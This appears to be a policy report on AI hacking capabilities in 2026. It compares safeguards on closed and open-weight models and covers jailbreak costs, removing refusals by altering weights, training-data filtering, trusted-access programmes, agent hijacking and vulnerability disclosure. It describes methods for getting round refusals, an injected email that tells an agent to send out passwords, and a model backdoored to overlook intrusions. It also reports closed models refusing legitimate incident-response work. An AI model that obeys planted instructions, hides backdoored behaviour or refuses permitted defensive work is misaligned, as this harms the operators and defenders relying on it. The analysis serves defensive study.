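At least one forecast has underestimated how quickly these capabilities spread. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available in 6 to 12 months, but going by ExploitBench, it took about three.

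Defenders' head start runs from the day they can use a closed model to the day attackers can download one with similar abilities. For members of Project Glasswing, it lasted from April to the end of August. A water company outside the programme could not use Mythos Preview in those months, so it benefited only if a member found flaws in the software it runs and the software's makers released patches in time.

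## Test whether safeguards hold after release

Someone who has downloaded a model that can hack still has to get it to do so. But most safeguards against misuse work only while the developer is running the model.

| Safeguard | Closed model on its developer's service | Open-weight model on its developer's service | Downloaded copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training-data filtering (leaving dangerous material out) | Works unless the model gets the material another way | The same | Works until someone supplies the material or trains the copy on it |
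| Trained refusals | Work, but some users get around them | The same | Work until someone removes them |
| Filters on requests and answers | Work, and the developer can improve them | The same | Absent unless the user installs them |
| Account checks | Work, except against false identities and stolen accounts | Work, but a rejected customer can download the model | None |
| Monitoring | The developer sees all use | The developer sees only its own customers | None by the developer |
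| Bans | Work until the user gets another account | A banned customer can download the model | None |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | The developer can end its own service | Existing copies keep working |

Z.ai, for example, both publishes its open-weight models and sells access to them. On its own service, it has much the same control over access as OpenAI or Anthropic. Baptista and Chen report that it promised to limit GLM-5.3's most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. But Help Net Security reports that the downloadable version refused none of the 13 attack scenarios in Irregular's tests. Z.ai's identity checks therefore didn't keep these abilities from anyone who downloaded the model.

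### Requests that don't sound malicious

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks that could serve either research or harm. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI could not complete one of the tests.

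CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, wrote 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which also tended to make its answers less detailed. But GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks that did not state a malicious purpose, even though each task could run to 300 exchanges.

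The two results are compatible if SaferAI's tasks looked like ordinary technical work, which seems likely. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 to refuse requests that sound criminal, but people can ask for an exploit without sounding criminal.

A model that refused every request for an exploit would also refuse professional testers. The developer of a closed model can exempt vetted testers through trusted access. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this for people who download it, and the attackers it most wants to stop can remove the refusals anyway. An open-weight developer therefore has less reason to make refusals strict, though strict refusals would still deter casual users who don't know how to change a model.

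CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so its results apply to the downloaded model. It cautions that Z.ai's service might behave differently, especially in tests of safeguards. It also calls its results a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model, because it only varied the prompts and did not alter the weights.

### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

Anthropic did alter the weights of the next model, GLM-5.3. The model refused an openly malicious hacking request, and Anthropic's researchers then tried three ways around the refusal. Kumari reports that the model complied 64 percent of the time after a simple change in how they presented the request, 92 percent when they interfered with its reasoning, and every time when they used a copy altered to weaken its refusals.

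Fasano and colleagues, who ran the tests, report that these attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Only the 64 and 92 percent results can be compared directly with Claude's, because outsiders can't alter Claude's weights. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* warns against reading the 100 percent figure as the failure rate of the model Z.ai published. That figure shows what a user can turn the model into.

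Making the altered copy took about 2,200 hours of chip time, which cost roughly $4,400. The published GLM-5.3 had refused more than 90 percent of standard sets of harmful requests. The altered copy refused about 3 percent in one set, 2 percent in another and 12 percent in a third. It did as well as the original on tests of scientific ability, and on some hacking tests its score fell by only a few percent. Z.ai's training had therefore made the model refuse harmful requests without removing the underlying skills from its weights.

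Most attackers would not have to spend the $4,400. Several developers published their own altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its release.

Tom's Hardware is less impressed by these findings. It points out that the unaltered GLM-5.3 refuses about as often as Anthropic's models, that altered open-weight models were already common, and that people mostly make them for simulated attacks. It also objects that few people have the hardware to run an altered GLM-5.3 at a useful speed. But the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash refused only 14 percent of harmful requests after Anthropic altered it.

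Anthropic chose which attacks to try on both its own models and its competitor's. The comparison would be stronger if an outside group had put the same effort into finding attacks designed for Claude. But CAISI, which has no product to sell, also thinks the refusals of open-weight models can be removed.

### Closed models with weak safeguards

Anthropic's results for Claude do not apply to every closed model. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI tested four closed models under identical conditions. It built a program that combined known types of jailbreak in many ways and sent several hundred thousand prompts to look for universal jailbreaks, which an attacker can reuse. FAR.AI defines these as methods that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as hacking or biology.

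FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It estimated what an attacker using its program would have to spend to find a universal one:

| Closed model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
| --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all the fields tested; $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |
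| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |

In July 2026, then, an attacker could have found a way around Grok 4.5's hacking safeguards for far less than Anthropic spent on altering GLM-5.3. Keeping the weights closed gave xAI the means to protect its model, but xAI did not use them well. FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will try others, so the weakest safeguards among similarly capable models matter more than the strongest. By the same reasoning, once an open-weight model can carry out a particular attack, even perfect safeguards on Claude won't stop attackers from using that model instead.

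The $14,000 figure is not a guarantee for the two stronger models, because FAR.AI's estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. In a separate test, experts at AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including in long agent tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

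In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that testers had got around the safeguards of every system they tried, but that the time they needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. More capable models were hardly any more resistant, with differences in capability accounting for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance. Davies credits the improvement to the work developers put into safeguards. The strength of a closed model's safeguards therefore tends to depend on how much its developer invests in them.

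### Repairs, bans and recalls

A jailbreak for a closed model can stop working if the developer changes the safeguards. OpenAI did this after AISI found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but AISI could not confirm that the repair worked because a configuration problem prevented it from testing the final version. Outsiders therefore had to rely on OpenAI. FAR.AI says that a known defence exists for every weakness it found, and that other developers already use these defences in their products. If so, xAI and Google could have fixed the weaknesses without waiting for new research.

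Developers can't fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that one fixed piece of text could get around DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals on many different requests. Once someone shares such a text, people with little skill can reuse it, and it will keep working on that version of the model indefinitely.

An attacker who searches for a jailbreak on a hosted service also risks being banned before any attempt works, while someone with a downloaded copy can practise in private for as long as they like. Attackers can get around bans by opening fraudulent accounts or using stolen keys, as those who copied Claude's answers and some ARTEX users did. But bans still force attackers to keep finding new ways to get access, and give the developer more chances to notice them.

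Withdrawing a model is the most drastic measure. In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to US citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day later. Z.ai could not have withdrawn its model in the same way.

Within three days of GLM-5.3's release, other developers had converted it into versions for different kinds of hardware. By 2 September, users had downloaded one set of these conversions 74,544 times, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Converting a model is a routine way to make it easier to run and does not in itself remove refusals. Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people ran the model or misused it. But a recall would have had to reach all of those copies, on machines that Z.ai could not identify.

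### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights

If users can remove refusals because the skill is still in the weights, a developer might do better to keep the model from learning the skill. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this idea in biology by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on data filtered to remove text that could help someone make a biological weapon. The filter first flagged documents using a list of suspicious terms, then used a smaller model to select which of them to remove. The study also trained a model on the unfiltered data for comparison.

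The filtered models had much less knowledge of biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore that knowledge, as an attacker might, by training the models on text about such threats. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 updates to their weights and 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times the resistance of existing safeguards that developers add after the main training.

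The improvement makes sense because undoing the filtering takes more time, money and knowledge of the subject than removing a refusal. An attacker can remove a refusal only by changing how the model responds to certain requests, but to undo the filtering, they have to collect the missing material and teach it to the model.

Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. *Deep Ignorance* found that some safeguards added after training helped with this, and it recommends combining them with filtering. But none of the defences tested withstood an attacker who retrained the model and also supplied the missing text. The models were also less than a hundredth the size of GLM-5.3, and larger models may be better at working out what the filter removed. The paper is good evidence that a safeguard can survive publication for some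 time, but it is not evidence that one can last against a determined group, or that filtering would work for hacking knowledge.

### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

A model can write software, summarise contracts and answer most questions about biology without being trained on how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Documents on that subject are a small and fairly distinct part of the training data, so a developer can remove them without making the model much less useful.

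Hacking has no such boundary. Writing the exploit for the water company's login program requires understanding how an overlong user name overwrites memory, but so does noticing the mistake and writing the patch. A thorough filter would have to remove programming textbooks, bug reports and records of earlier patches, and the resulting model would be poor at programming. The developer could instead remove only malicious programs and detailed accounts of attacks, but a model good at programming could probably work out much of what was missing.

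A model can also acquire hacking skill without reading about it. A computer can check whether an exploit works, so a developer can let a model try thousands of times and reinforce the attempts that succeed. Axios reports that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise hacking in controlled environments. This practice came after the model's main training on text, so filtering that text more strictly would not have prevented it. Dangerous biology is harder to learn by trial and error, since many results depend on slow laboratory work that a program can't score.

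Z.ai could have left the hacking exercises out of GLM-5.3's training as a kind of safeguard. But GLM-5.3 also had more training in ordinary programming than GLM-5.2, and it isn't clear how much each kind of training contributed to its improvement at building exploits. AISI has suggested that hacking ability may be a by-product of general progress in coding, reasoning and working independently. If so, a developer can't limit a model's hacking ability without also limiting much of what customers pay for.

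In the last part of an infrastructure attack, the intruder has to understand pumps, valves and industrial controllers. Most users would not miss this specialised knowledge if it were filtered out of a model, but the filter would mainly hinder an attacker who could not get hold of the manual. When Claude found the gateway to the pumps at Monterrey's water company, it read the manufacturer's documentation during the intrusion. A filtered model could do the same, since the models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use information that someone gave them.

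## Find out what defenders and operators gain and lose

A filter that blocks attackers can also block the people investigating an attack, as Hugging Face found in July 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers.

### Hugging Face's defence

Hugging Face already used a language model to sort its security alerts, and this system flagged the break-in. Staff then had to work out from a long log, which included decoy actions, what the intruder had done. They wanted AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, list the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and extract traces of the attack.

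They first tried leading closed models through the developers' APIs. Fortune identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. The analysis required sending the models large amounts of real attack material, such as commands and exploit code, which the developers' filters blocked.

A filter has trouble telling investigators from attackers because an investigator asking what exploit code does may send the same code as an attacker trying to get it working. The difference is who owns the servers and who has permission to test them, and a user can lie about both, as the GTG-1002 hackers did. CNA reports that such deception has made AI companies wary of relaxing their safeguards.

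Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials in it, stayed within the company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to vet a model they can run themselves before they need it. It also says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Others drew broader conclusions. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, as saying there was "no reason to limit American models" on tasks that Chinese models handle. Clément Delangue, whose company depends on open models, said that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) overstates the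 case in reporting that Hugging Face could detect the intrusion only with a Chinese model. Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 with the analysis after detection and does not name the model that sorted the alerts.

The case shows that filters on closed models can block legitimate work in an emergency, and that an open-weight model was good enough to do that work. Nobody has published a comparison on the same log, so the case doesn't show that GLM-5.2 read logs better than Opus or Fable would have without filters. Hugging Face also has engineers and computing power that most water companies lack. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* describes a similar experience with closed models, but two anecdotes don't show how often this happens. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws a more modest lesson, that defenders shouldn't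 assume their tools will accept real attack material.

On 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme. Trusted access can solve the problem Hugging Face had, but only for organisations that join before an attack.

### Trusted access at Anthropic

Anthropic first gave a small group access to Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that eleven partners, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to look for flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open source security groups.

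In June the programme grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, according to Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* reports that the new members included energy, water and healthcare organisations.

In May, Anthropic published early results in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

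Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open source projects. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated serious. About 91 percent were real, and 62 percent were as serious as rated. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. By early June, they had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

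In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models and criticizes Anthropic for not releasing the details. Anthropic says that publishing them before people have installed the patches would help attackers. That is a good reason for delay, but outsiders can't check the total of 10,000 until Anthropic publishes the details. Mozilla's result is stronger evidence of a benefit to defenders because it is a count of flaws that Mozilla has already fixed.

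Defenders without special access can fix many vulnerabilities too. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was generally available, to patch over 2,100 in three weeks.

Anthropic also runs a verification programme for security professionals, which had begun by May with a single level of access. Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers, all of which include Mythos models:

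| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, checking whether a flaw is real | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | Break-in tests of critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques | 25 | None |

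Hugging Face's log analysis would belong in the first tier, but even there, a two-day wait is long when an intruder gains control of servers in less than 13 hours.

Individuals prove their identity with a passport or similar document, and organisations supply their registration details. Every organisation must also use multifactor login and replace its access keys at least weekly. The higher tiers require background checks. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the top tier, and members of Project Glasswing are moving into it.

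Approved users still can't ask for help with physical damage or extortion, and the filters may block some permitted work. Anthropic normally keeps records of users' activity to look for misuse, and it can withdraw access whenever it sees any that breaks its rules.

### Trusted access at OpenAI

OpenAI admitted more people earlier. In April 2026 it began expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. They could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI trained to refuse less security work. For example, it could check a compiled program for malware without the source code.

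OpenAI's later programme, Daybreak, has two levels. Daybreak Blue covers common defensive work with OpenAI's ordinary models, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised hacking models. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported 2,000 approved "organizations and workspaces" in September. One organisation can have several workspaces, so the number of organisations may be lower.

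In the same announcement, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical help for defenders with few resources. It wants them to use this support within six months and gives priority to US water systems, electricity grids, local governments and small banks. After the attacks on US water systems in the summer, it had offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free model use. OpenAI says teams used that earlier offer to develop patches and confirm fixes, but it gives no numbers. Since much of the $1 billion is access to OpenAI's own products, the sum is a poor measure of how much safer the utilities will be.

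### Who is left out

Łukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that defenders are at a disadvantage if their access is restricted while attackers can still get capable models. In the early months, access depended heavily on an organisation's size or connections. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview.

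The objection has weakened for small utilities, which can now apply to both companies. OpenAI is also running a pilot with MS-ISAC, an organisation that helps state and local bodies with security, to train an initial group of water and public sector staff. A small utility's bigger problem is that it may have nobody to run the model, judge its findings and install the patches. Publishing the weights wouldn't solve this, and running a downloaded model takes more expertise than using a hosted one.

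Volunteers who maintain open source software can apply as individuals for Defense Access, which lets them check whether a reported flaw is real. They need a paid account, and they can't get Red Team Access on their own. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers. A volunteer who doesn't want to give a US company a passport scan can use an open-weight model instead.

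Foreign defenders have the strongest complaint. Anthropic's Project Glasswing covers more than 15 countries, and OpenAI plans to extend its subsidies abroad, but both companies are subject to US orders. The order of 12 June 2026 barred foreign use of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even by Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic decided it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, according to Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline*. Fable 5 had been available for three days. Any power company that relied on either model, whether French or American, would have lost it that evening.

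The case for restricting access is that every new member gives attackers another possible way in. Some applicants will lie, and criminals can steal the accounts of honest ones. Access had already leaked in April, when contractors obtained a key to Mythos Preview.

Developers can reach more defenders by giving them a model's results without giving them the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service that scans a customer's code with Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask the model to write an exploit. Anthropic is also working with security companies to put Mythos 5 into products that utilities and hospitals already use, and OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced a similar programme. This kind of access suits routine code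 checks well, but is less suited to an investigation like Hugging Face's, where staff don't know in advance what they will need to ask.

How much a restriction protects depends on what attackers can already download. In April 2026 no open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview, so keeping it from unknown users made sense even though some honest defenders couldn't use it. Z.ai has since released the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly matches Mythos Preview at building exploits, so refusing a volunteer access to a model of that level now protects much less. The case for restricting better models, such as Mythos 5.1, is still strong.

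### The Open Secure AI Alliance

On 27 July 2026, NVIDIA announced a group that would build open tools for defence. Many of its member companies had signed an open letter against banning open-weight models days earlier, and Anthropic did not join the group. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* cites the Hugging Face case as proof that defenders need advanced models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. It concedes that people can misuse open models and remove their safeguards, but argues that closed models carry such risks too. NVIDIA sells the chips that run these models, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

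By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes the alliance's first joint product, draft guidelines for sharing information about incidents involving AI agents. Organisations would report incidents and near misses in confidence. The people running the exchange would warn those affected, look for recurring failures and publish advice.

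The members have also contributed many separate tools. NVIDIA's OpenShell limits what an agent can see and do on a computer. Capital One and Visa published programs that direct models to search code for flaws, and Cisco released two small models that locate known vulnerabilities in a codebase. CrowdStrike adapted a small NVIDIA model to write search queries for security logs and reports 96 percent accuracy in its own tests. Some of the tools are older than the alliance, including NVIDIA's Garak, which checks models for weaknesses.

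Tools like these can matter more than the choice of model. The security company Semgrep tested how well several systems find a common website flaw that lets one user open another user's records. Its score rewarded finding real flaws and penalised false alarms. GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent and two set-ups of Claude Code scored 37 and 28, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. Semgrep's own product, which guides models through a procedure designed for the job, scored between 53 and 61.

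A defender can use the alliance's published tools without applying to an AI company, which is an advantage over trusted access. But the alliance has not reported how many flaws its members have fixed with these tools, so nobody can yet compare its results with Project Glasswing's.

### Choosing a model for a utility

Suppose a water company wants an agent to read its security logs, check its programs for flaws and help staff during an attack. It could run an open-weight model on its own machines or pay for a closed one.

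A company's logs can contain passwords, network maps and details of unfixed weaknesses. If the company runs its own model, it can keep all of this on its premises. A member of Anthropic's verification programme normally has to let Anthropic retain records of its use, although Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store those records in cloud systems they control.

An open-weight model isn't always cheaper. Hosting companies charge less for GLM-5.2 than Anthropic charges for Opus, but a company that runs the model itself has to buy or rent the hardware. trackr.live's *GLM-5.2 Is Frontier-Adjacent and Open-Weight. Your Sandbox Config Is the Control Now* concludes that a hosted service costs less when use is low or irregular, and that self-hosting pays off with heavy, steady use. A small utility that mainly needs help in an emergency would probably pay more to run its own model than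 to use a hosted one.

**Independence.** No supplier can withdraw a downloaded model, block its answers or close the company's account. The June order is the clearest example of that risk with closed models. But nobody else looks after a downloaded model, so the water company would have to build its own filters, logs and limits on use. If it didn't, an intruder in its network could use the model to plan the rest of the attack unnoticed.

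**Tampered copies.** In 2026 somebody uploaded a fake version of an OpenAI privacy tool to Hugging Face. For about 18 hours, anyone who loaded it also ran a program that stole their login details. The security company HiddenLayer found six related uploads, one of which used the name of DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The water company can reduce this risk by downloading only from the developer's own page and using Safetensors, a file format that stores weights without letting the file run code. Safetensors doesn't show whether someone has changed the weights. A stranger could train a model to miss certain flaws and publish it as a faster version of a popular one. Anyone who uses a converted copy has to trust whoever converted it as well as the original developer.

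**Hidden behaviour.** The original developer could also have trained the model to do something its users don't want. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models gave answers in line with Chinese government positions, and that this was built into the models themselves, so downloaded copies would do it too. Political censorship hardly matters when a model is reading a water company's logs. A more serious possibility is a model that behaves well in tests but ignores an intrusion when its input contains a particular signal. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 covers the model's abilities, refusals and resistance to hijacking, but does not include a search for hidden signals.

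The company can test its own copy of an open model for as long as it likes, and can disconnect it from the internet so that it can't send anything out. It can't examine a closed model's weights, so it has to trust the developer. A hosted service can also hide where the data goes, as Moonshot and DeepSeek did, if Anthropic's account of the forwarded requests is right.

**Planted instructions.** An agent that reads emails and documents can mistake text in them for instructions. In an attack that CAISI calls agent hijacking, someone exploits this by hiding instructions in material the agent will read. For example, an email that appears to come from a pump supplier might contain an instruction to send the company's passwords to an outside address.

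In 2025 CAISI found in a simulated environment that agents using R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model it tested, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using leading US models. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* reports that attackers got DeepSeek V3.1 to send phishing emails, which trick people into giving up their passwords, in 48 percent of cases, but never got GPT-5 to send them.

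That result no longer describes open-weight models. In July 2026, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 agents access to simulated emails, calendars and documents and tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, none of which worked. It then used a program that designed attacks for each model and improved them with every attempt. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the US closed models.

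The second test is more relevant to a utility, even though it covered only one malicious task and one way of planting the instructions. A model that resists known attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones. An upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well against older attacks, but CAISI hijacked it far more often with new attacks designed for it. As with jailbreaks, an attacker who knows which open-weight model the water company uses can practise on a private copy.

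If Z.ai made GLM more resistant to hijacking, the water company would benefit only after someone there noticed the new version, tested it and installed it. The developer of a closed model can update it for every customer at once, but an update can also disrupt a customer's procedures. A downloaded model stays the same until its owner replaces it.

For a utility without security staff, a closed model inside a security company's product is probably the safer choice, since a badly maintained local model would add a new weakness. A larger utility can use a closed model for routine code checks and keep a tested open-weight model on an isolated machine for investigations that a supplier's filter blocks and for logs containing passwords that shouldn't leave the building. Neither model should be able to send commands to the pumps, because someone could hijack it.

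## Compare the speed of finding flaws with the speed of fixing them

Attackers can exploit a flaw after someone finds it and before operators install the patch. Better models help both attackers and defenders find flaws faster, but they do much less to speed up installation.

### From discovery to installation

Suppose a researcher finds the overlong user name flaw in the water company's login program and reports it privately to the program's maker, who writes and tests a patch. Until the patch is ready, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet under an agreement called an embargo. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* explains that suppliers further down the chain get advance notice so they can have protections ready when the patch comes out. The maker then announces the flaw and releases the patch. The water company installs it, perhaps after testing it or waiting for a supplier.

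Attackers can overtake defenders at several points. They may find the flaw first, or hear about it from someone who breaks the embargo. If the program is open source, the patch may appear in the public code before it reaches users. Once the patch is out, attackers can compare the old and new versions, see that the new one checks the length of the name, and work out the attack. The patch gap is the time between a patch becoming visible and a user installing it.

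Keeping the source code secret does not close this gap. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Claude Mythos Preview built 8 complete attacks from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. Each attack gave an ordinary user full control. The model also built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches.

A patch can also get held up on its way to users. In mid-October 2026, Linux developers fixed a flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system, that let attackers take over some servers from the internet without logging in. Hackaday reports that Ubuntu and Red Hat, which package Linux for millions of machines, were still listed as vulnerable on 31 October. By then somebody was scanning the internet, apparently for servers with this flaw.

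### Anderson's argument that openness helps both sides equally

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, concluded in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that under ideal conditions, publishing a program's source code makes the program neither easier nor harder to attack.

He started from the way testing removes flaws. Each flaw i has a size Eᵢ, the chance that a single test exposes it. The chance that the flaw survives t tests is about e^(−Eᵢt). An attacker's next attempt succeeds if it exposes a flaw that the defenders missed, so the program's failure rate is the sum over all its flaws:

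F(t) = Σ Eᵢ e^(−Eᵢt) ≈ K / t

The constant K reflects the program's quality when testing began. Testing removes the large flaws first and leaves many small ones, so doubling the amount of testing only halves the failure rate.

Now suppose the maker hides the source code and this makes every flaw λ times harder to find. Each flaw's size shrinks to Eᵢ/λ, and the formula becomes:

F(t) = Σ (Eᵢ/λ) e^(−Eᵢt/λ) ≈ (1/λ) × K / (t/λ) = K / t

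The difficulty factor λ cancels out because it slows testers and attackers equally. If λ is 10, then 1,000 tests without the source code achieve only what 100 would with it, which leaves ten times as much for attackers to find. But the attackers also search ten times more slowly, so they succeed as often as they would with the source code.

The result depends on several assumptions. The failure rate follows K/t only if the program has many flaws of widely varying sizes. Attackers and defenders must search in similar ways, and secrecy must slow both by the same factor. Defenders must also remove every flaw as soon as they find it, without adding new ones. Anderson knew that real companies break these assumptions, for example by delaying repairs that bring in no money. His argument is most useful for working out which side benefits when a particular assumption fails.

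Anderson was asking about publishing the program that people attack, whereas publishing a model's weights releases a tool for finding flaws in other people's software. The makers of that software have no say in the decision. The two sides also start from different positions, because defenders have already spent years testing with older tools, and attackers can use the new one from the day of release to search for the flaws that remain.

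Extending Anderson's formula gives a rough answer for this case, which he did not model. If the tool finds flaws m times faster, attackers succeed at a rate of mK/t on release day, m times the old rate. After defenders have used the tool for time s, the rate falls to mK/(t + ms).

Suppose a program has had ten years of testing, and a new tool finds flaws ten times faster. If everyone gets the tool at once, the failure rate jumps from K/10 to K. If defenders have it to themselves for four months, roughly the open-closed lag, the rate on release day is still about 0.75K. If they also put thirty times their usual effort into testing during those months, the rate is about K/11, slightly lower than before the tool. So a closed developer's head start helps defenders little unless they do far more testing than usual in that time and fix what they find.

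### Swire's conditions

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), law professor Peter Swire compares how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. In his model, secrecy works best when it stops the first attack, when attackers seldom try, learn little from each attempt and don't share what they learn, and when defenders can change the defence before the next attempt. For example, a covered pit can catch the first intruder, but it won't catch a hundred intruders who tell each other where it is.

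Attacks on software are usually more like the case of the hundred intruders. Attackers can try millions of times with almost no effort, learn from every failure and share working code. Secrecy therefore helps only briefly. An announcement tells attackers little they wouldn't soon discover, and it lets defenders protect themselves.

How much defenders gain from learning about a flaw depends on whether they can act on it. Announcing a browser flaw helps most users because their browsers update themselves, but announcing one in a pump controller may tell attackers how to get in months before the water company can install a patch. Publishing a model's weights raises the same problem for many products at once, because the model can help users find flaws in both browsers and pump controllers.

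### PHP2Shell, from discovery to patch

Several serious flaws that became public within about a week in October 2026 provide a test of these arguments. The most alarming were two in PHP, together known as PHP2Shell. PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers behind roughly 70 percent of websites.

When a PHP program reaches its memory limit, PHP abandons its current work and jumps to its clean-up code. If it was halfway through building some data, the clean-up code may treat the unfinished data as complete. An attacker who sends the right sequence of web requests can place their own data there and make the server run their commands.

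PHP's developers had noticed signs of this problem in 2024. According to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題*, nobody had found a practical attack then, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking existing software. The developers could not agree on a fix, and work stalled.

The security company Calif began an audit on 30 July 2026. On 11 August one of its researchers reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found another route on 24 August, and OpenAI found a further one on 18 September. PHP's developers made the repair their top priority from 11 August but took 71 days to release a patch.

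Closed models played a large part in the discovery. Ryan Austin, a researcher at Calif, used GPT-5.6 Sol. But ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* quotes security consultant Daniel Card as saying that a human decided where to look. Austin warned that no model finds every flaw "with simple prompts". Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, said in a statement reproduced by thezvi that his team found the same issue by asking a leading model to "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP". But a researcher had already told Lorenc that something was coming in PHP, which made the search much easier.

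The embargo then broke down. PHP had planned to release the patch on 22 October. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the sequence in UTC:

| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers spread online, with a false release time but no technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announced that it would release the patch a day early |
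| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally published a video of the attack working, and copies spread after it deleted the original |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard released software containing the repair, more than six hours before the agreed time |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP's new time for releasing the patch |

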